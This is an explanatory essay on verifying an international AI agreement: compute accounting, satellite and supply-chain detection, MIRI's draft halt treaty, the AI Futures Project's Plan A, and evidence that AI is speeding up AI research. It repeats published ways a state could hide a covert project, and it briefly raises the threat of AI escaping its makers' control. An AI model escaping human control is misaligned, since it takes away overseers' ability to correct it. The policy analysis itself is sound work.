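# Can a verified international AI agreement be reached before covert AI development becomes easy?

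## What it takes to build advanced AI, and what a state would have to check

A verified international AI agreement is an agreement between states to limit AI development, under which each party can check, by means it trusts, that the others comply. States have not signed one so far. The argument for trying is that some dangers cross borders, such as AI that helps terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, or AI that its makers can no longer control. The argument for acting soon is that checking gets harder every year, because AI research needs fewer people, chips spread, and a given capability takes less computing power. If so, a secret project that other governments would notice today might be easy to hide in a few years, and states would have limited time to negotiate.

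Whether that argument holds depends on what goes into an advanced AI system, and on how much of it anyone can see from outside.

### Chips, power and the units for counting them

*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the report, attributes the rapid advance of AI to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Skilled people are also needed to find the better algorithms. Computing power is the easiest of these four inputs to count.

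The computing power for advanced AI comes from AI chips, specialised processors that can cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that companies install in data centres by the hundred thousand. Because there are many makes of chip, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes many of the standard estimates in this field, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method compares chips' specifications, and their actual performance can differ.

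SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, is the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a capital cost of roughly $36 billion and 946 megawatts of power for the computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Worldwide AI computing capacity had reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

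An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity, roughly as horsepower is for an engine. The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, compares 10^27 FLOP to running a standard laptop for 30 million years, so training Grok 4 would take the laptop about 15 million years.

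One multiplication connects the two units:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × share of the peak achieved

An H100 can do about 2×10^15 8-bit operations a second. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its estimate for a leading 2026 model on 200,000 H100s. Running them for three months at 40% of their peak speed gives about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. If that's about right, the newest models have used more compute than Grok 4, though this is inferred from the likely number of chips and isn't a figure from the companies.

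By the same formula, a developer with fewer chips can complete the same training run by taking longer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million, though these figures are quite uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague. Colossus 2 could supply that many chip-hours in a little over nine days, if the work divided perfectly. An owner of 10,000 H100s would need almost three years. By then the leading developers would be doing much larger runs, since the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. So a state with few chips can repeat an old run, but it won't catch up that way unless better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

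All of these figures describe training, the process that creates or changes a model. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Developers have trained leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) over more than 100 days, while inference continues for as long as anybody uses the model. Both can run on the same chips, so an inspector who sees a hall of busy machines may be unable to tell whether they are doing training or inference.

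Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with the year's use split roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Published figures for a model's "training compute" can omit these experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, for example, uses the term only for the final run. A treaty that capped only the final run would leave most of the computing at a lab like OpenAI unrestricted.

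### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to miss, even for analysts with no right to inspect them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, building by building. Its analysts judged that one hall was operating because the fans on its cooling towers had left coloured smears in the image, a sign of motion. They later saw water vapour condensing above the towers. At another hall, the clues included cars parked outside. From the cooling equipment, company disclosures and their knowledge of Huawei's chips, they estimated the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts.

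Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, though its own pages list Colossus 2 at both 946 and 1,246 megawatts. That is accurate enough to identify a very large data centre. But Epoch finds candidate sites through company announcements, news outlets, other databases and social media, and a state hiding a data centre would try to keep it out of all of them. Epoch also finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to spot. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 100 megawatts can run nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents, which on paper could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three months. Intelligence agencies have better cameras than Epoch, so its limits don't show what a determined state would miss, but a site large enough to matter can still look unremarkable from orbit.

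Data centres leave other traces as well. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list five kinds of evidence that a state can gather without the suspect's permission. Infrared cameras can detect heat, and electricity grid data can reveal an unexplained load. Customs records may show a surge of chips into a region whose known data centres don't need them. Banks can flag the payments, and insiders can disclose the project. The paper also describes ways to evade each method. A cheat could bury the building and pump its heat into a large body of water, put it inside a power plant, buy through shell companies, use older or domestically made chips, and keep the organisation small. Doing all of this at once would take extra money and time, which is somewhat reassuring, but the paper doesn't estimate how much.

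Chips may be easier to track than data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for following chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centres. One reason is that many smaller sites can increasingly work together as one. Another is that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

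Algorithms and data leave almost nothing to photograph. Tens of trillions of tokens of text, at about four bytes each, fit on a shelf of hard drives. A finished model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, fits on one portable drive. Better methods and data can also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, which is called algorithmic progress. On several benchmarks, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model, scores about as well as Grok 4, which has almost 90 times as many parameters. Stanford HAI credits this to careful pruning and selection of the smaller model's training data. Benchmarks are narrow tests, and similar scores on several of them don't make the two models equally capable, but this trend makes it harder to police AI by counting chips.

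People are somewhere in between. A research team has no heat signature, but its members have colleagues and travel records, and some might report the project out of conscience. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, three of which depend on staff: whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary espionage. These could start soonest because they require no new technology. But nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A project that let AI systems do most of the research would need to share the secret with fewer people.

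### Why rivals want verification before limits

The United States and China would be the most important parties to an agreement. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* attributes 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI's list of notable models released in 2025 includes 50 from American institutions, 30 from Chinese ones, and five from South Korea, which ranked third. The American lead in hardware is large (the Horinger data center in China has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the US), but a limit on only one of the two countries would leave the other free to continue. Other states, especially Taiwan, matter for what they supply.

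Neither state wants to hold back alone. A state that limits itself while its rival carries on falls behind, and it may still not be safe. Baker and colleagues give the example of an insecurely developed system that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or that escapes control and does damage worldwide, which could harm the careful state too. The fear of falling behind already affects domestic rules. In 2023 and 2024, lobbyists defeated a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would hand the American lead to China, and the Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals during a debate in which some called failure to develop the greatest threat to security. These episodes are evidence that the fear influences legislators, and weaker evidence that verification would reduce it.

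Verification means the processes and tools that detect violations or give confidence that there are none, such as satellite photographs that reveal an unreported data centre. Enforcement is what the parties do to prevent or punish a violation once they know of it, such as imposing sanctions. Some devices could do both, for instance a chip that reports a forbidden use and then switches itself off. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such tools and want any enforcement action to require approval from several parties, because anyone who controlled the tools alone would have power over everyone else's AI.

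Verification has to come before enforcement because a threat of punishment only deters a state that expects to be caught. Verification is useful even when enforcement is weak, because a state that discovers cheating can stop restraining itself, and knowing this makes signing less risky. But the state has to learn of the cheating in time. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is "early", before the cheater has gained any meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that violations would very likely be detected. They leave the response to a violation for future work, and Scher and Thiergart also set it aside, so readers of this literature can easily overestimate how much detection solves.

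Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check declared activity, confirming that models and their outputs were produced as their developers claim and that they pass whatever tests the agreement prescribes. Much of this would happen in declared data centres, whose owners have reported their location and chips to the other parties and which those parties can monitor. The second is to search for undeclared activity, which could use unaccounted-for chip time in a known data centre or chips that nobody has reported. Even perfect checks of declared activity would not reveal chips held at an unreported site.

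Inspectors don't always need to catch the offence itself. In nuclear non-proliferation, others can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is in violation, and an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. But inspection can expose models, data and code to theft, so a state may resist it even if it has nothing forbidden to hide. Even a rule that inspectors can fully check may not prevent the danger, since a training run can stay under a FLOP limit and still produce an unsafe model.

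Scher and Thiergart also allow that a treaty might be unnecessary. If the United States kept its lead by controlling chip exports and protecting its models very strongly against theft, it could govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. This approach would suit the United States better than China, and would work only while that lead lasted.

### What counts as a covert project

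A covert project is AI development that breaks an agreement and that its backers hide from the other parties. It could take place in a secret building, or in a declared data centre whose operator records a forbidden training run as ordinary customer traffic. People often use "covert" for cases that meet only one of these two conditions, but this definition requires both.

A state that announces it is leaving an agreement and resumes development is acting openly, so the other states know at once and must decide how to respond. But if it secretly trained a model for a year before the announcement, it ran a covert project during that year.

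A country that never signed the agreement would not violate it by developing advanced AI, however dangerous the work. Inspectors would have no right to enter, and signatories could respond by bringing the country into the agreement or controlling its supply of chips. A signatory that moved its own forbidden work to such a country would be running a covert project abroad.

Ordinary commercial secrecy causes the most confusion because it is so common. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 80 were released without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time of several of their largest systems. This breaks no rules, and a company could keep all of this information from competitors and still show inspectors whatever an agreement required. Secrecy is therefore poor evidence of a covert project, and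 a real one would not stand out by withholding this information.

A firm that broke the rules without its own government's knowledge would also fit the definition, but Scher and Thiergart worry more about well-resourced states. Without limits, developers put their largest runs in a few enormous data centres because that is efficient. Scher and Thiergart expect cheating to look different, since a state evading a ban would have reason to accept the inefficiency of spreading the work over many small sites. Even data centres with about 5,000 chips might therefore need monitoring.

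## What the window is, and why it differs between agreements

The window for an agreement is the period in which states could both negotiate it and verify it well enough to make signing worthwhile. It opens once governments are willing to sign and have tools that can check compliance. It closes when a covert project could reach a dangerous level of capability without the other parties noticing.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would first need major investment in monitoring equipment. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the report concludes that states could verify rules on AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It is harder to predict when governments will be willing to agree. Leaders may accept limits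 only after AI has frightened them, and if covert projects are already easy to hide by then, there will never have been a window for a verified agreement.

The window closes gradually, as the chance that a hidden project succeeds rises. No inspector can rule out cheating completely, so states would have to decide how large a chance they can accept, which depends on what they expect to happen without a deal. A state that expects an AI race to end in disaster should accept weaker verification than a state that expects to win it.

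### Signing in time and staying verifiable

The last date on which signing is useful differs from the date until which a signed agreement stays verifiable, because an agreement can itself slow the trends that make cheating easier.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. They also think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a dangerous project would need a million H100-equivalents today. If the trend continued with no agreement, the project would need fewer than 10,000 after a little over four years, and could then stay hidden.

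Now suppose an agreement restricts research, so that the computing needed falls by a factor of only 1.5 a year. If states sign today, that amount takes about 11 years to fall to 10,000. If they wait three years, it will have fallen to about 37,000 when they sign, and the agreement will stay verifiable for only about three more years. Each year of delay shortens the verifiable period by 2.7 years.

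The deadline for signing therefore depends on the agreement's purpose. In this example, states that need ten years of restraint have to sign within about six months, while states that need only three years of restraint can wait three years. Both deadlines move earlier by however long the checks take to install. The real deadlines could be later if inspectors learn to find smaller sites, or earlier if a cheater spreads its chips over many small sites.

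### The argument for an expiry date

The case that negotiators are running out of time has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A covert project needs skilled people, AI chips and a minimum amount of computing power.
2. Each of these needs is shrinking or becoming easier to hide.
3. Verification will not improve fast enough to keep pace.
4. An agreement that the parties cannot verify is not worth signing.
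5. So negotiation has an expiry date.

The second premise has to hold for every input, because a covert project needs people, chips and computing power together, and inspectors only have to find one of them. If AI systems replaced nearly all the researchers but the project still needed a data centre the size of a small town, satellites could find it. The need for an input can also shrink for years and still be easy to spot, so a downward trend isn't enough for the argument, and the third premise has to compare speeds.

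The fourth premise would not hold if two governments were each so afraid of losing control of a very powerful AI that neither would build one, even if it could do so in secret. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its proposal considers this possible, but says it would take much more conviction than signing a deal that both sides can check. That seems right, because each government would have to be convinced of the danger and also believe that the other was.

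States can also narrow an agreement to the part they can verify. As Scher and colleagues recount, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The argument's conclusion therefore applies to one agreement at a time, and the window may still be open for one rule after it has closed for another.

### A halt to frontier development

The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a non-profit that expects human extinction if anyone uses current methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition through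 an Executive Council, where each would have a veto.

The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 500 times that, so frontier training would end. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

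Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The threshold follows from the training limits. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Despite the 120-day deadline, the appendix on finding chips allows two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, though it has inspectors monitoring sites above 10,000 on the first day.

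Chip limits would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that lets developers train models outside monitored sites, or that produces better AI chips. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady improvement. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

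Inspectors can't enforce the research ban by watching chips. In a later post on covert projects, a researcher at MIRI cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent innovations took less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors stationed in former AI companies. The researcher concedes in the same post that the team hasn't yet precisely defined the banned research or settled on a way to verify the ban. This gap is serious because the chip limits lose their value within a few years without the research ban.

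The inspections have another weakness. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection, but the Council can call for one only by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, and they are the two states best able to run a large covert project. A veto would look damning, and the draft lets other parties respond to credible evidence with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its AI clusters and chipmaking equipment.

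Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it immediately, but they acknowledged that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously good enough to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Once models can do research, inference becomes dangerous too, and inspectors have to know what users are asking the models to do. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder than detecting a training run, and perhaps impossible. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that AI was already writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although it had not fully automated their research. The agreement may therefore already need the controls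 on inference that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

### Plan A: slower development in the open

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, would let development continue. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

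Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the project, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because so few companies can design or make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large sites, and expect to find all but about 1.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. The equipment for these checks would take a year or two to develop.

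Companies keep training models at these sites, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. Progress speeds up in the early 2030s and pauses in the middle of the decade, when AI systems reach the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of these systems, confined to secure data centres, then work on making more powerful AI safe. If they haven't succeeded by 2040, the pause can continue.

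In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo adds a requirement that developers publish nearly everything about their research, including model designs, training methods and safety techniques, while keeping customers' conversations private. Outside researchers could then spot unsafe practices, and each government could see whether the other's companies were keeping to the deal.

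Publication also helps cheaters, who can read the results. One critic in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects open research to lead to an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He would restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and place Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese labs. Another commenter replies that both governments would then know the algorithm and could use it in secret, so the deal would be no more stable.

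Plan A gets most of its progress from adding chips and heavily limits progress in algorithms. The reason, according to a team member in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that new algorithms spread to covert projects, but new chips in audited data centres do not. This approach should work against a gradual leak of small improvements, but it would do less against a single breakthrough, because a covert project would only have to read about it once.

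Adding chips creates a different danger, because if the deal collapsed, both countries could start racing again with 10 or even 100 times the computing power they had before. Kokotajlo therefore wants each country's new data centres either to have a kill switch that its rival controls or to be built in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without starting a world war.

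### What each agreement has to detect

Both proposals rely on tracking chips, but inspectors would be looking for different things.

| Possible violation | Under the halt | Under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | Any unregistered cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Enough chips to reach dangerous capability before about 2040 |
| Forbidden training at a declared site | Any run above 10^24 FLOP, or an unapproved method in a run above 10^22 | Training that exceeds the shared ceiling |
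| Misuse of finished models | Any use for banned research | Secret use of expert-level AI to speed up AI research |
| Research by people | Small teams improving algorithms, even on ordinary computers | Frontier research that developers fail to publish, or that breaks the limits on algorithms |

The halt is easier to verify at declared sites. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, the draft requires its owner to switch off the chips, and inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power without new technology. States could therefore begin to verify a halt sooner than they could verify Plan A, but the halt would cost the companies that own the chips much more.

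The halt is more demanding away from declared sites. The MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Even 10,000 could perform 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. That alone would not be a disaster, since dozens of existing models took more computing to train. But at the same speed per chip, 500,000 chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 12 days, if the work divided perfectly, and could keep going for years. The researcher hopes that too few chips will escape monitoring to be a major concern, and notes that chips wear out. At the upper end of the range, though, the halt's safety would depend almost entirely on the research ban.

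Plan A can tolerate more hidden computing than a halt can, because legal AI projects continue under it. A secret project with 100,000 chips would give a state little advantage over rivals who legally use many times that number, whereas under a halt it might be the only project in the world making progress. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors estimates that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. He gives it around a 10% chance of secretly reaching the level of top human experts before 2040. This reasoning addresses the fear of being overtaken better than the fear of losing control of AI, because other countries' larger supply of chips would not help much if a small project built a superintelligence that escaped.

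The agreements also have to last for different lengths of time. The halt has no end date, and its drafters want room for decades of safety research. Alexander gives three reasons to finish Plan A within a decade or two: governments may abandon the deal, the hidden chips may eventually be enough, and training may come to need so little computing power that a university's computers could do it. Ordinary devices are still far from that point. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

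Some designs fall between the two. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests restricting the chip supply and letting algorithmic research continue, though the chip shortage would slow that research. He thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Inspectors would not need to judge what researchers are thinking about, but they would have to find smaller clusters each year.

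Plan A may also have an earlier deadline than its title suggests. In the story, the deal starts in 2029, a year before AI can do all of an AI company's programming. The team member who discusses *Additional research for Plan A* is comfortable with that start and would prefer an earlier one, but finds covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after that point. He also expects governments to become more willing to make a deal as the effects of AI grow, which favours a later date. The story assumes slower AI progress than Kokotajlo expects. He told 80,000 Hours that his median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a president who takes office in January 2029 and signs that year will be too late for the plan as written.

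## Fewer researchers: what is lost when AI does the research

One reason to want a deal before AI can do AI research is that inspectors can question the people working on a secret project. A project that left most of its research to AI would need fewer people, so inspectors would have fewer to question.

### How researchers help inspectors

MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and reports a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier work. Broader counts are much larger, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions or tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. A MIRI researcher's gut estimate is that if the top 500 people stopped working on frontier AI, its algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate.

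An intelligence agency can keep track of 500 people. If 40 of them stopped publishing, left their jobs and moved to the same city, the agency would probably notice, even if none of them told anyone why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing, and guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb.

States could also put their own people inside the companies. Under the halt, a company such as OpenAI would stop creating new models and only build products around existing ones. MIRI suggests that the United States and China place a few auditors there, with enough access to be confident that no forbidden research is happening. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant.

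Inspectors could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues point out that interviews, unlike whistleblowing, can reveal a violation that the employee did not mean to disclose. To protect trade secrets, they would limit interviewers to a narrow range of agreed questions. Scher and Thiergart would hold the interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. They would also offer whistleblowers asylum and provide reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance.

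Wasil and colleagues note that a cheater can avoid inspections of AI companies by doing the forbidden work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Tracking individuals helps detect this, because the organisation would have to recruit from the same few hundred experts.

But it would only have to do so while the work needs experts. When the MIRI researcher wrote the post, people still did most AI research. The researcher expected verification to become harder once AI systems did most of the research, and gave this as one of the main reasons for wanting an agreement sooner. Nobody knows how long it will take AI to pass what the post calls a "point-of-no-return".

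### How much safer a small project is

Suppose that each insider, meaning anyone who knows enough to expose a project, has the same chance *p* of doing so in a given year, and that insiders act independently. With *n* insiders, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is:

chance of exposure in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured the yearly chance that an insider will expose a covert project. If it were 0.1%, an invented figure, a project with 1,000 insiders would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and a project with 50 would have a 5% chance. Over five years, the chances would be 99% and 22%. To make the small project as likely to be exposed as the large one, inspectors would have to raise each insider's yearly chance of exposing it twentyfold, to about 2%.

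On these assumptions, automation greatly helps cheaters. The formula understates this help if a smaller staff is also more carefully chosen. A leader who needs only 50 people can choose the most loyal, and if each had a 0.01% chance of talking in a given year, the project's yearly risk of exposure would be about 0.5%.

Insiders also don't decide independently whether to talk. They work for the same government, under the same guards, and have heard the same justification. If one of them is too frightened to talk, the others probably are too. The table shows what happens if the average insider's chance of talking stays at 0.1% a year but there are some projects where nobody ever talks.

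| Assumption | 1,000 insiders | 50 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| No project is airtight; each insider has a 0.1% chance | 63% | 5% |
| Half of projects are airtight; 0.2% chance in the rest | 43% | 5% |
| Nine in ten projects are airtight; 1% chance in the rest | 10% | 4% |

In the last row, a project with twenty times as many insiders is only two and a half times as likely to be discovered. Where secrecy depends mostly on how tightly a government controls its scientists, automating their work lowers the chance of discovery less, because having many scientists did little to raise it.

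The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that such control is possible. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning these weapons in 1972. A year later it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines while secretly developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax and plague. At its height Biopreparat employed around 30,000 people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in 1979 killed at least 66 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on tainted meat. The scale of the programme stayed hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

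If only 1,000 of Biopreparat's staff had understood what the work was for, and each had independently had a 0.1% chance a year of exposing it, the chance of it staying secret for 16 years would have been about one in nine million. So either the average chance of exposure was much lower or the insiders' choices were closely linked, and probably both. Biopreparat limited what each group of staff knew, the KGB watched them, and few could travel abroad. Many of the staff also believed that the Americans had a similar programme.

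Biopreparat is an imperfect test because the convention provided no inspectors, interviews or safe reporting channel, so a scientist with doubts had almost nobody to tell without fleeing the country. An AI agreement with asylum guarantees and regular interviews should do better, though we can only guess how much. Even a well-placed defector may not make a government admit to a covert programme. When British and American officials visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, more than a year after Pasechnik's defection, their hosts still denied that the work was offensive. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

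Automation may therefore affect the two main parties unequally. Employees of American AI companies can change jobs, talk to journalists and resign in public, so a large secret project in the United States would probably leak. If China can control its researchers more tightly, a large project there is less likely to leak to the Americans. Replacing researchers with AI would then weaken the check on American cheating more than the check on Chinese cheating, while most American critics of a deal worry about the reverse.

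The formula also leaves out how much it helps inspectors to know whom to watch. If a project needs some of the 500 best researchers in the world, inspectors can start with 500 names, rather than the tens of thousands they would face if it needed only competent engineers to supervise AI systems. In that second case, the 50 people involved may never have published a paper. Losing the short list seems at least as serious as losing potential whistleblowers, and it happens even in a country where nobody would have reported the project.

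### How much of the research AI already does

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

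METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the multiple falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But AI still cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

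In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers' work must speed up about tenfold to double the pace of AI progress, though this figure is very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, work must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which is four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

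With such AI, 50 people on a covert project could do the work of 500. On the earlier assumptions, that would reduce the yearly chance of exposure from 39% to 5%. But according to Cotra, Anthropic has used AI to go faster while still growing its workforce at roughly the old rate. Nobody has shown that a small team can match a frontier company by adding AI, and the tenfold figure assumes access to Anthropic's models and computing power.

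AI's abilities appear uneven in OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development. Its researchers presumably hand over tasks that they expect agents to manage, so 46% is not the share of all research that AI can do. But watching over training runs is tedious work that would otherwise need people at all hours, so a covert project would benefit from automating it.

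*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models decide which experiments to run, a skill that was expected to be harder to automate than coding. Each model worked on eight open-ended research problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so differences in coding skill could not affect the outcome. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The study compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem, drawn from 24 experts, with at least two per problem.

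Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, needed 2.3 times less computing power than the experts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be slight. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the doubling time is a steady 14.6 months if progress is measured by final score instead. The models also worked on research problems they were given, whereas choosing a good problem is a large part of a senior researcher's job.

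The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward after METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, even if those humans were the best in the world. All the forecasters now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, the group's earliest median forecast, Kokotajlo's, was the end of 2028.

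The forecasters used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's detailed model has a median of February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the runs that match METR's findings. But these methods overlap, because METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the new forecast.

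METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Past forecasts, however, have been too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI improving AI.) Before the assessment, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model put the chance of the speed-up that the group now infers below 4%. The group's forecast moved this far in three months and could move again, but a negotiator who assumes that human researchers will still be essential in 2029 is taking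 a large risk.

The redactions also bear on verification, because a Chinese inspector would come from just the kind of competitor that Anthropic was guarding against.

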